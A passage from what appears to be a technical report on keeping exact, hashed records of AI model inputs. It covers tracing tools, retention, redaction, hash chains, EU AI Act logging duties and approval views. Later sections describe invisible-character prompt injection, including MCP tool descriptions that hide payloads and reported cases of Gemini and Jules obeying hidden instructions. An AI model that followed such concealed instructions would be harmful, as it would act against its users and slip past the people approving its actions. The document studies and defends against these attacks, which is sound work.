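The references also take space. If each request lists a 32-byte hash for every piece it contains, the lists add 1,275 × 32 bytes, or about 41 KB per session. Recording only a pointer to the previous request's list and the new piece's hash avoids most of that.

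Each stored piece of a request body must be a slice of the original bytes. If the software parses the request and stores each message as text, it loses the escapes and the punctuation between messages, so it can't rebuild the exact input. Reassembling each body right after storing it and comparing its hash with the original's is a simple safeguard. This check also catches mistakes when an agent replaces its older history with a summary, since later requests then no longer begin with the stored pieces.

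### What tracing tools capture by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose formats let different monitoring tools share traces and logs. Its generative AI conventions name the fields for recording a model call. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The details below come from the version on the project's website before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

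By default, software that follows these conventions records no instructions, inputs or outputs. This protects privacy and saves space, but the trace of the phishing message would show little more than the model's name, some settings and the number of tokens. A developer can turn on the `gen_ai.input.messages` field, which holds the conversation as structured data, though the software may filter or shorten the conversation. The conventions have fields for sampling settings and for both the requested and the reported model, but none for a hash of the input, its original bytes or its encoding.

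For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference in the trace. That fits the record described above, but the document's instructions for writing such references are still only a "TODO". The suggested upload function receives the messages before the software turns them into a JSON string, so it never handles the bytes that go over the network. It may also change the messages, and any copy in the trace then contains the changed text. OpenTelemetry does include a helpful rule that the upload should run even for requests whose traces the system discards to save space.

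Products differ in what they capture:

| Product | Text captured by default | Optional capture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | None; prompts are redacted | Request and response JSON |
| Copilot in VS Code | None | Prompts, instructions, tool arguments and results |
| Claude API trace export | None; "Metadata only" | "Full content" |
| Claude for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook | Prompts, tool inputs and outputs, and document addresses, once a company has set up a collector | |

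The Copilot entry comes from OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, and the last row from Anthropic.

Claude Code comes closest to saving the request body. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a setting, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, that is off by default. Setting it to `1` puts the request inline in the log but cuts it at 60 KB. In the 50-turn session above, that limit would cut off the end of the request from turn 31 on. Setting it to `file:` followed by a folder name writes the request to disk at full length and logs a pointer. Both options write the request's parameters as JSON, and the documentation guarantees neither the exact bytes sent over the network nor a hash. The inline copy also leaves out the model's reasoning from earlier turns. The logged length is in UTF-8 bytes for files but UTF-16 units for inline copies.

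Approval logs have a similar gap. Claude Code logs whether someone accepted or rejected a tool call, and can include the command, but not what the person saw. The command in the approval event may also differ from the one that ran, because the permission step can rewrite it. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* likewise lists the decision for each tool action in Cowork, another of its agent products. An "accept" entry therefore can't show whether the person who accepted could see a hidden character.

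A team can fill these gaps without replacing its tracing tools by saving each body with the httpx function above and adding the hash and file location to the trace as custom fields. Doing this at the HTTP client or a gateway is probably easier than changing every agent framework, because each framework takes substantial engineering, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). But a gateway records only the requests that pass through it, so the application still has to supply the origins, removals and approvals.

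### Does research on audit trails call for exact bytes?

General guidance recommends logging inputs but doesn't specify which layer to log. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of agents to log inputs, tool calls, parameters and outputs, among other things. A survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), lists similar sources for a common trace format. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a broader record that links technical events in a model's lifecycle to the people who approved them. A company could follow all three and still log only the stripped copy of "funding".

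Designs for actual recorders are more specific, but most treat a request as a set of fields. *AgentRewind* (2026) stores the messages, model parameters, tool descriptions and response for each model call, and hashes a canonicalized version of the input. *Chronicle* (2026) saves inputs and outputs with the model version and sampling settings, but removes secrets and changeable details before storage. This is good practice for a testing tool, but a record meant as evidence would need an entry for each removal, like the one for TAG SPACE. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) selects records of exchanges between agents and links them so that an investigator can detect later changes, but not a character lost before the software selected the text.

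A search of this work found no design that specifies a byte-for-byte copy of every layer. The closest is *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), a study of how reliably language models perform as measuring instruments. Its software logs every attempt to reach a model, both before and after the call. It saves the raw response with a SHA-256 hash, and the request body with two, one canonical and one labelled "wire-order". Keeping the fields in the order of transmission doesn't guarantee identical bytes, because characters can still be escaped differently. Researchers therefore already save request bodies with two kinds of hash routinely, but this log covers requests from an experiment, which involved no emails, extractors or human approvals. A company would also have to record the approval view and the layers before the request.

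## Keeping exact inputs: retention, privacy, integrity and legal duties

The example record holds one harmless word, so a company could keep it indefinitely. Real mail also contains home addresses, sick notes and passwords, and a record of the exact input keeps them all. It also keeps any hidden instructions, which could still affect an AI model that reads the record. Cleaning the stored copy would reduce these risks, but it would also remove the evidence the company kept it for.

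### What each retention option gives up

| Option | What it keeps | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Full retention | Every exact input | Privacy; one theft exposes everything |
| Short full retention, then hashes | Everything recent | Old text, unless somebody else has a copy to compare with the hash |
| Random sample | A fair picture of ordinary traffic | Most individual incidents |
| Flagged inputs only | Whatever the detector recognised | Whatever it missed |
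| Encryption with restricted access | Everything, for people with the key | Quick searches, and all the text if the key is lost |
| Redaction | Readable text without the personal data that the tool found | The exact bytes |

Storage is cheap enough, at the earlier estimate, that cost is rarely a good reason to delete text. Privacy is a much better one.

Keeping only a sample of inputs is a poor way to prepare for incidents. A company that keeps a random 1% of its inputs has a 1% chance of keeping a particular phishing message. If the sender sent 20 such messages, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes an automated checker for the EU's AI law, treats logging only a sample as a gap.

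A company that keeps only flagged inputs keeps only what its detector could recognize at the time. If the detector looks for tag characters but not variation selectors, the company discards messages that hide text only in variation selectors. If it improves the detector a month later, it can't recheck those messages.

Encryption combines well with the other options. If each record has its own key, destroying the key makes every copy of the record unreadable, including copies on backup tapes. But encryption doesn't protect against misuse by the people who are allowed to decrypt.

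A sensible default is to encrypt every exact input and keep it for a fixed period, then delete the text and keep the hashes and event records for longer. Flagged inputs and those in an open investigation stay until somebody closes the case. The fixed period should be longer than the company usually takes to notice a problem, so thirty days is too short for a team that reviews its assistant once a quarter.

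### Hash first, redact afterwards

Suppose the phishing message also contains a telephone number, and the logging software replaces it with "[PHONE]" before calculating a hash. If the sender's mail provider later produces the original message, its hash won't match the one in the log, so the company can't use the hash to tell the original from a genuine but unrelated message. The company could redact the new copy and compare again if it still has the same version of the software. But a match would show only that the rest of the text is the same. The text replaced by "[PHONE]" could have been a different number, or a number with a sentence hidden inside it.

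Invisible characters also interfere with redaction. If an invisible TAG SPACE character sits between two digits of a number that should be redacted, a rule that looks for consecutive digits will miss the number, and the redacted copy will still show it in full. A tool that strips invisible characters first will find the number, but its output will no longer show that the TAG SPACE was there.

The following order avoids both problems:

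1. Save the exact bytes in a restricted store before any clean-up.
2. Calculate their hash. For short or guessable text, put a salt (a string of random bytes) in front of the text before hashing, and store the salt with the original.
3. Encrypt the original and its salt under a key that belongs only to this record.
4. Search for personal data in a temporary copy without invisible characters, then translate each position found back to its place in the original bytes.
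5. Make the redacted copy from the original. Record the position, length and type of each removal and the version of the tool, but not the removed text.
6. Hash the redacted copy separately, and give ordinary log readers only that copy.
7. At the end of the retention period, destroy the key and record the deletion.

The salt prevents the guessing attack described in the previous section, but once the company has destroyed the salt, it can't use the hash to confirm a copy that somebody else produces. A company that expects disputes can keep the salt longer than the text, restrict who can read it, and accept that those people could still try to guess the text.

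Sometimes a company must show part of an input to a supplier or a court. If it salted and hashed each piece of the input separately, it can withhold one piece and hand over the others with their salts, and the recipient can still check those against the log. If a tool finds a password or an access key in the input, the owner should also change it, since other copies may exist.

### A chain of hashes, worked by hand

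A hash stored beside a record offers little protection against an administrator, who can change the record and calculate a new hash. A hash chain makes this harder because each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash.

Real chains use a function such as SHA-256, but this toy version can be checked by hand. Each entry's number is the sum of its UTF-8 byte values. To get the entry's link, we multiply the previous link by 3, add the entry's number, and keep the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous link.

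| Entry | Text | Number | Calculation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "funding" with TAG SPACE | 1438 | 3 × 0 + 1438 = 1438 | 438 |
| 2 | "approved" | 865 | 3 × 438 + 865 = 2179 | 179 |
| 3 | "sent" | 442 | 3 × 179 + 442 = 979 | 979 |

Now somebody removes TAG SPACE from entry 1 to hide that the company received it. The entry's number falls to 747.

| What the person changes | What a check finds |
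|---|---|
| The text of entry 1 | Entry 1 gives 747, but its stored link is 438 |
| The text and link of entry 1 | Entry 2 gives 3 × 747 + 865 = 3106, so 106, but its stored link is 179 |
| The text of entry 1 and all three links | The links 747, 106 and 760 agree with each other |

The last change succeeds unless someone outside the administrator's control has a copy of the old final link, 979. The company therefore needs to send the latest link regularly to another organisation or to a store that nobody can overwrite. An administrator can still rewrite or delete entries made since the last outside copy, so a busy system might send the latest link every few minutes.

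The toy function offers no real protection because rearranging the letters of an entry leaves its number unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

A chain also shows tampering only when somebody recalculates it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI law into questions for developers, including whether a system raises an alert when someone tries to tamper with the logging. A nightly job that recalculates the links and compares them with the outside copies would raise such an alert for changes to old entries.

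None of this shows that entry 1 was accurate when it was written. If the application had removed TAG SPACE before writing the log, the entry would have contained plain "funding" from the start, with the link 747, and every later check would pass. Evidence of the entry's accuracy has to come from somewhere else, such as the nightly test string or the sender's copy of the message.

The company can delete the text of entry 1 without breaking the chain. If it keeps the entry's number, 1438, it can still check all three links, because they depend on the entries' numbers and not directly on their text. In a real log, each link should likewise depend on the record's hash rather than on the record itself.

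### Custody after somebody takes a copy

The chain protects records while they are in the log, but it doesn't cover what happens to a record after an investigator exports it. The *Good Practice Guide for Digital Evidence* (2012), from Britain's Association of Chief Police Officers, sets out principles that also suit a company's internal inquiry. Nobody should change data that a court may rely on. Anyone who has to open the original must be competent to do so and able to explain the consequences. Investigators must record every process they apply, in enough detail for an independent person to repeat it and get the same result. One person is responsible for making sure that everyone follows these principles.

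For text with invisible characters, the main danger is an innocent one. An investigator opens the exported file in an editor, saves it, and the editor changes a line ending or drops a character. NIST, the US standards institute, advises companies in its 2006 *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* to examine copies and to use hashes to check that the originals haven't changed. A custody record for the request body in the earlier example could be as short as this:

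| Time (UTC) | Person | Action | SHA-256 of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April, 08:10 | Employee 12 | Exported `bodies/H4` from storage | H4 |
| 9 April, 08:25 | Employee 12 | Gave employee 40 a working copy | H4 |
| 9 April, 11:40 | Employee 40 | Finished the examination; checked the export again | H4 |

The store also needs a log of who views records without changing them. AESIA (2025), the guide to AI records from Spain's AI supervision agency, suggests logging who opened a record, with what level of permission, from where and when. It also recommends separate copies for everyday access, so that readers don't put the main store at risk. The guide also says that someone must authorise and document each destruction, and that nobody may destroy records involved in legal proceedings without clearance. An automatic deletion job therefore needs a way to exempt individual records and their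 encryption keys.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets logging duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III and certain safety-related products covered by the laws in Annex I. An assistant that summarises office mail would normally fall outside both groups, while one that filters job applications would generally be high-risk.

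Under the Act, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A "deployer" uses the system for work. A company that builds its own recruitment assistant on another company's hosted model can therefore be the provider of that assistant.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Each must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection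 law, provides otherwise.

Article 26 requires customers to keep only the logs "under their control", so it doesn't require customers of hosted models to keep a token sequence they never receive.

For most high-risk systems, the Act requires logs of events but does not explicitly require them to contain the input. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Logs for these systems must include the input data that led to a match, which in AESIA's example is an image of the face. The definition of input data quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page covers "data provided to or directly acquired by an AI system" that the system uses to produce an output. It does not distinguish between source bytes, extracted text and a request body, so even this exception does not require a byte-for-byte copy.

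These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them without rewriting the three articles:

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products under Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
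| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

For some Annex I products, the Commission may also limit the logging requirements where other EU product law protects people equally well. The same amendment lets the EU's AI Office order companies it directly supervises to keep data that the Office needs to assess compliance, which could stop a planned deletion. With some exceptions, these companies include providers whose system runs on their own general-purpose model.

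Several researchers argue that the Act's aims require more than logging the events it lists. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that Article 12 and the duties to report serious incidents imply that companies must be able to reconstruct what happened from records that others can examine. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) notes that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty without showing that human oversight, a separate duty under Article 14, was possible. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues for logging how people delegate to a system and check its work.

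The argument about oversight is convincing for approvals, since a log entry containing only "accepted" doesn't show what the employee could see. It is weaker as a claim about what the law requires, because Article 12 doesn't specify which fields to log. *ComplianceAtlas* lists an "input reference" as a mandatory field, but the article contains no such field, and a hash or file name would be enough to serve as a reference. AESIA's non-binding guide likewise includes the input's identification, source and type among the usual contents of a record.

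### Technical standards are still drafts

Companies will probably look to technical standards for the detail that the Act leaves out. Two are relevant, both still in preparation. Voting on the international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), was open until 10 February 2026. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to it and connects logging to the Act. Smith (2026) reports in *Two standards, one architecture* that by 5 June the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comments. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the first logging duties apply.

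The drafts seem to follow the Act in concentrating on events. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the international draft calls for logs to contain error codes and messages, failed operations and recovery steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft prescribes no fixed format. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the text of the European draft, mentions input data in only one heading in its contents list, in the part on remote biometric identification.

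Neither the AI Act nor EU data-protection law requires a company to keep byte-level copies of a model's inputs, and nothing in the published outlines of the two draft standards suggests that those standards will require it. A company that keeps such copies does so by choice, and has to justify that choice when the inputs contain personal data.

### Data protection sets the upper limit

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can ask an organisation to delete their data, with exceptions that include legal obligations and legal claims. The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, and the European Union kept that rule when it amended the Act.

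The blog datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. That works for a log of events, but it is a poor argument for keeping the full text of every email for six months, since the Act doesn't require the text. "In case something goes wrong" is also too vague a purpose. A regulator could test a more specific one, such as "to establish within 90 days what an outsider's message contained, if the assistant takes an action that nobody approved".

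If a high-risk system writes complete inputs into its automatic log, the two laws can conflict. The text is arguably part of a log that the company must keep for six months, even if the company needs it for only 90 days. The exception for data-protection law may resolve the conflict, but avoiding it is safer. The company can keep the time, origin, versions, hashes and decision in the event log, and store the exact input separately with its own deletion date.

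Encryption and hashing reduce the risk to people, but the GDPR may still apply to the data. A company that holds the key can still read the encrypted message. A hash may also count as personal data if somebody can use it to single out a person or confirm a guess about them. The deletion schedule should therefore cover hashes and salts too, with a longer retention period where the company can explain why it needs one.

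### A stored input can act again

An instruction hidden in the phishing message can still affect an AI model that reads the stored copy later. Suppose the mail assistant ignored the instruction, but a month later an employee asks a different AI tool to list the unusual messages in the log. The tool retrieves the stored text, and its model decodes the instruction and follows it, even if the employee never opened the message. This tool may have access to every log in the company, so it could do more damage than the mail assistant could have.

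The handling rule is that a stored input stays untrusted for as long as it exists, and no AI tool that can act on anything may read it. In practice:

- Search the store with ordinary programs, which compare bytes and don't follow instructions in them.
- Keep exact inputs out of company-wide search, the document collections that assistants draw on, agents' long-term memory and training data.
- Give AI log tools the event records, with times, hashes and lists of code points, but without the text.
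- If an investigation needs a model to read the text, use one with no tools, network access or secrets, and have a person check its output before any other system uses it.
- Mark each exported file as hostile, and open original attachments only on an isolated machine, since they may also contain malware.

Escaping text or encoding it in Base64 makes it safer to store and display, but not safe to give to a model. Many models can read Base64 or write a short program to decode it, as some did with invisible characters in the Reverse CAPTCHA tests. Redaction isn't a defence either, because a tool that removes names and telephone numbers isn't designed to remove a sentence addressed to an AI assistant.

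## Showing reviewers the exact input, and choosing to flag, remove or block

If the company keeps exact inputs away from AI tools, people have to read them. An employee may have to approve an email before the assistant summarises it, or a command before an agent runs it, and an ordinary text box will show only "funding", without any invisible characters. The company needs an approval view that shows what the model will receive, and a rule for handling invisible characters before they reach the model.

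### Making the approval view match the model's input

Many AI agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server describes each tool to the agent. Rashidi (2026) found in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that the tool description a person approves can differ from the one the model receives.

Rashidi's main remedy is a byte-faithful approval view. It either shows a visible placeholder for each character that a reader would otherwise miss, or doesn't display the description until the program has normalized it. Rashidi would put a placeholder wherever the program's font has no glyph for the character, but that test would miss some characters, because HarfBuzz hides default ignorable characters even if the font has glyphs for them, and a font may contain a blank glyph for a zero-width space.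 A developer should use the character's Unicode properties to decide whether it needs a placeholder. If the program cleans the description before showing it, the model must get the cleaned version too.

A tool's description can change after the user approves it, so showing the exact text at approval isn't enough. MCP lets a server announce that its tools have changed, but the announcement only prompts the agent to fetch the list again, not to ask the user again. Rashidi proposes that the agent store a hash of the approved definition and ask for consent again if the server later returns a different one under the same name. Package managers, which install software components, already pin hashes this way.

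The details of the hash matter:

- It should cover the whole definition, including the descriptions and default values of the tool's parameters, because the model reads those too.
- The agent should hash the canonical JSON form described earlier. A server that merely reorders its fields then won't trigger a new prompt, but one that adds a single TAG SPACE will.
- The new prompt should show what changed, with labels for invisible characters. Otherwise the old and new definitions may look identical, and the user will probably click "allow" again.

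Rashidi simulated the reviewer's view by deleting invisible characters from the text, and tested neither people nor the approval dialog of any commercial agent. The work is good evidence that the protocol permits a mismatch, but it can't show how many people would notice a placeholder or understand it.

Approval views can also fail in simpler ways, as faults in OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, show. In March 2026, GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) recorded a fault in which the agent tied each approval to the displayed command, which had some spaces trimmed, but ran the untrimmed one. An extra space at the end of a program's name could make the agent run a different program from the one on the screen. In the same month, the GitHub Advisory Database (2026) listed a fault in which the screen showed text extracted from a command rather than the whole command. OpenClaw's developers fixed it by tying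 approvals to the exact command and keeping the extracted text only as a secondary preview. In July, GitLab added a case in which the screen cut off a very long command but the agent kept the full one to run.

None of these faults required a zero-width character, so an approval view has to show the complete text, including spaces at either end. The program should also check that the text it is about to run or send has the same hash as the text the person approved. If the text is too long for the window, the "approve" button can stay inactive until the reviewer has reached the end.

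Sometimes a reviewer needs to see two versions of the same text. A proposed change to Gemini CLI, Google's terminal coding agent, provides both for web addresses that contain look-alike letters. The confirmation dialog shows the address as people would read it, along with a warning that shows its actual encoded form. The dialog calculates the warning's height so that it always fits. The same layout would suit invisible characters, with the ordinary text above and the labelled text below.

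### Ways to show TAG SPACE

This table lists several ways to make the hidden character in "funding" visible. Its last column follows from the screen reader behaviour described earlier, so a team should check it with its own voices and braille tables.

| Method | On screen | In speech or braille |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | funding | May be the same as the plain word |
| Placeholder | fun▯ding | The box may be silent, and doesn't identify the character |
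| Count | funding (1 invisible character) | Clear, but gives no position |
| Inline label | fun[TAG SPACE U+E0020]ding | Ordinary words and digits, in the right place |
| Escaped text | fun\u{E0020}ding | The backslash and braces may be silent |
| Hex | 66 75 6E F3 A0 80 A0 64 69 6E 67 | Exact but slow: 32 characters, with spaces, for one word |

For most reviewers, the best display is a count followed by the text with inline labels. The count shows that there is something to look for, and the labels show where it is. The labels should be real text rather than images, so that colleagues who use screen readers can read them. Hex is better kept behind a button for investigators.

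This Python function adds labels for all default ignorable characters, and for control characters other than the tab and line feed:

```
import re, unicodedata

HIDDEN = re.compile(
    "[\x00-\x08\x0b-\x1f\x7f-\x9f\xad\u034f\u061c\u115f\u1160"
    "\u17b4\u17b5\u180b-\u180f\u200b-\u200f\u2028-\u202e"
    "\u2060-\u206f\u3164\ud800-\udfff\ufe00-\ufe0f\ufeff\uffa0"
    "\ufff0-\ufffb\U0001bca0-\U0001bca3\U0001d173-\U0001d17a"
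    "\U000e0000-\U000e0fff]")

def show(text):
    return HIDDEN.sub(lambda m:
        f"[{unicodedata.name(m[0], 'no name')} U+{ord(m[0]):04X}]", text)
```

`len(HIDDEN.findall(text))` gives the count. The function replaces each hidden character in the displayed copy instead of putting a label next to it. Otherwise, direction controls would still rearrange the line, including the labels.

Since early 2026, OpenClaw's approval prompts have replaced invisible format characters with visible escapes, while leaving the command stored for execution unchanged, according to *Security*, OpenClaw's record of the code change. Under this rule, the altered word would appear as `fun\u{E0020}ding`. This is the right design, but the rule covers only Unicode's "Format" category, which leaves out variation selectors, control characters and unassigned code points.

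The text can also contain something that looks like a label. In OpenClaw's prompt, a command containing a zero-width space looks the same as one in which somebody typed the eight visible characters `\u{200B}`. A separate count of replaced characters distinguishes the two. If the text shows one label and the count is zero, somebody typed the label.

Labels can make some text harder to review. A sentence written in 50 tag characters would become 50 labels in a row, so it is better to show "[50 tag characters]" and put the decoded letters in a separate box marked as untrusted. An ordinary program can do the decoding without a language model. Labels would also break up words in Persian text, so the view can show that text normally with a note such as "14 non-joiners, all between Arabic-script letters", and offer the labels on request.

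LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, offers functions that detect or remove hidden characters in text shown on display and approval screens. Removing them protects the terminal and prevents outside text from adding false lines to the screen. But if the application removes them only from the screen, the person will approve clean text while the model receives the original. The application should either use the detecting function on the approval screen or send the model the same cleaned text.

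### What Microsoft's detector found

A company that receives thousands of emails a day can't practically show a person every invisible character, so a program has to choose which messages someone should review. Microsoft's experience shows what such a program is likely to find.

*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a detector that Microsoft built to find hidden instructions to AI models in email. "ASCII smuggling" means hiding text in characters such as tags. After Microsoft excluded the three flag emojis that had caused false alarms, most of the remaining reports were still harmless. These came from email-security gateways and mailbox providers, or from researchers forwarding or testing messages with tag characters.

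On 8 February 2026, the detector reported about 21,000 messages. The next day it reported more than 1.3 million, over 60 times as many. The weekend doesn't explain the jump, because the numbers had been low throughout the week before Sunday 8 February.

The researchers found that a sample of the new messages contained advertisements for business loans, with TAG SPACE splitting words such as "funding", and no hidden instructions. About 96% of the reported messages came from finance-themed domains, 148 of which were active on the first day. Daily volume peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February, almost stopped every weekend, and dropped sharply after 15 May.

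The detector had found a large phishing campaign, but as a detector of hidden instructions it had produced only false alarms in that sample. Under the same rule, a message reported on Sunday was probably harmless, while one reported on Monday was almost certainly phishing. A team should therefore record why each alert turned out to be true or false, because the number of alerts alone is not very informative.

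Other defences, such as checks on senders and links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters, so a tag rule adds little to a good mail filter for phishing. It may add more against hidden instructions, because a document from a trusted colleague can contain text copied from a hostile web page, which these checks might miss.

The campaign also shows why a company shouldn't rely on checking for one kind of character. Microsoft connected it to a larger operation that started before the senders adopted TAG SPACE and continued after they dropped it. ActiveCampaign, the legitimate marketing service that carried most of the mail, said its content checks gave the altered messages the same verdicts as plain ones. Those verdicts may often have been to let the message through, which would be compatible with the enormous volume.

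Another detector, the scanner in Embrace The Red's post on agent skills, reduces false alarms by giving a high rating only to a run of more than ten tag characters, or to more than 100 scattered through a file. A Welsh flag contains a run of six, which is below the limit. When the author scanned two public collections of skills, the scanner reported only typical emoji and a few test cases for security scanners. The limit is suitable for finding hidden sentences, but the altered "funding" would not get a high rating. A company that wants to catch both should report every tag character outside the three flags and use the length of the run to decide which reports to read first.

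### What flagging, removing and blocking cost

Flagging leaves the text unchanged and marks it for a person to review. It preserves Persian spelling and emoji, but it protects the model only if the system holds the text until the reviewer has decided. If the model has already read the message, the flag can only help a later investigation.

Removing characters is fast and needs no reviewer, so it suits large volumes, but it changes legitimate text. According to Zscaler's *Output Sanitization*, the security company's MCP server strips both zero-width joiners and non-joiners, all direction controls and soft hyphens from every tool result. For English names of network settings, this probably does no harm. A company that copied the same filter for its mail would damage some words:

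- **Persian.** The word *nāme-i*, "a letter", contains a non-joiner. Without it, the remaining letters spell *nāmhā-ye*, "names of".
- **Sinhala.** The usual spelling of "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner. Without it, the first word loses its normal joined form and shows a separate mark that silences a vowel.

Similar damage occurs in other South Asian scripts. A model can often guess the intended word from context, but it may misquote a name, and a search for the correct spelling may fail. The company should therefore keep joiners between letters of scripts that use them and remove them only where they have no function.

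Even a narrow filter can delete more than its author intended. The Java code that AWS publishes removes stray halves of surrogate pairs as well as tag characters. It identifies these halves by checking only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point. U+2D800, a rare Chinese character, ends in D800 and so looks like half a pair, and the code deletes it and the 2,047 Chinese characters encoded after it. A log of removals would reveal this the first time it happened.

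Blocking keeps the whole text away from the model. It is the safest choice when there is no good reason for the characters to be there. But it also gives outsiders a way to disrupt the company's work, because one added character can keep an invoice from the assistant. Blocked items should therefore go to a person rather than disappear. Google (2025) describes a reasonable way to tell the user. When Gemini's defences stop malicious instructions in a file it is summarising, the user gets a security notification with a link to an explanation.

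The rules that AWS suggests for blocking tag characters in Amazon Bedrock also need testing. AWS advises customers to check for false alarms with their expected traffic. They should also check for missed characters, because the five example phrases for one rule all encode characters outside the Tags block. The first, `\uDB40\uDD41`, is U+E0141, a variation selector.

### Store first, then filter a copy

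Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match", by stripping invisible characters first, is right for keyword filters. But if the company normalizes its only copy, it destroys the evidence that somebody altered the word. Publishing software may also destroy that evidence unexpectedly. The Language Log post on tag characters notes that WordPress, which many websites use, seems to remove them from the text it stores, and a company that saves a suspicious message only in such a system has no original to examine.

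The following order gives the filter and the investigator what each of them needs:

1. Save the exact bytes and their hash.
2. Search this original text for invisible characters and record what is there. After normalization, the warning sign is gone.
3. Make a comparison copy without any default ignorable characters, and run the keyword filters on it. The altered "funding" now matches.
4. Make a separate copy for the model, using the rules for that type of input. The comparison copy is unsuitable because it has lost the Persian non-joiners.
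5. Record the code point and position of every character removed from the model's copy.
6. Show the reviewer the model's copy, list the removals above it, and tie the approval to that copy's hash.

In the example record for "funding", the approved text and the sent text had different hashes. If the employee approves the filtered copy instead, one hash covers both.

### Who should do the filtering

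Google and the security company FireTail disagree about whether a model provider should remove tag characters. FireTail reported the problem on 18 September 2025, and Google took no action, according to Cyber Security News. In one example in *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, a calendar invitation is titled "Meeting" on the screen, but Gemini also reads out a sentence saying that the meeting is optional. This works even if the recipient hasn't accepted the invitation.

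According to BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google replied that such an attack "can only result in social engineering", the manipulation of people, and that a fix would not make users less prone to it. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) and TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* both took this to mean that users are responsible. FireTail's chief executive, Jeremy Snider, answered that removing opportunities for social engineering does make users safer. Infopackets' *Google Dismisses 'ASCII Smuggling' Attack in Gemini* reports that he advised organisations to consider turning off Gemini's automatic access to Gmail and Google Calendar until Google fixed the problem.

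Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection* says that Google had earlier accepted the underlying weakness as a valid bug, after the blog's author reported it in February 2024. Models at that time were less able to follow invisible instructions. In August 2025 the author showed that Jules, Google's coding agent, could follow invisible instructions in a task description and run code.

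Google's argument is partly right, because anyone who can send an invitation can also put a lie in its visible title, and no filter will stop that. But the usual advice against social engineering is to read the message carefully, which doesn't help when the deceptive part is invisible. The argument is even weaker for agents such as Jules, because hidden text can cause an action without persuading a person.

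Google's position does not seem to have changed much since. In late 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* found that Gemini 3 still followed instructions written in tag characters in Google's new coding tool. Google published a list of known issues for the tool and said it was working on fixes. But in the summer 2026 tests described earlier, two newer Gemini models obeyed such instructions in every trial, so Google had not solved the problem for customers of its API. The company does fix some related faults. Expert Insights' *Any Messaging App Can Deliver a Gemini Hijack* (2026) reports that Google mitigated one after security researchers showed that what a Gemini user hears could differ from what the assistant's security check examines.

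AWS takes the threat more seriously but leaves much of the work to its customers. It calls protective measures "fundamental components" of important AI applications. It also recommends keeping other defences against hidden instructions, because an outsider can write an instruction in visible text or split up the characters in ways a filter isn't designed to catch.

It makes sense for whoever controls both the screen and the model's input to be responsible for keeping them consistent. Google is responsible for Gemini in Google Calendar, since the user can change neither. A company that builds its own assistant on a hosted model is responsible for that assistant. It knows whether its staff write Persian, and it can save the original text before filtering, which the provider can't do for it. If it relies on a provider's undocumented filter, it has no log of what the filter removed.

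### Rules for each type of input

The table below assumes the company has saved the original bytes. "Stray tags" are tag characters that aren't part of the three recommended flags, and "joiners" includes non-joiners. The rules for stray tags also apply to the unassigned code points in the same default ignorable range.

| Input | Stray tags | Joiners and variation selectors | Direction controls | Hold for a person if |
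|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed chat message | Remove and tell the user | Keep where the script or an emoji needs them | Keep | Tags spell words |
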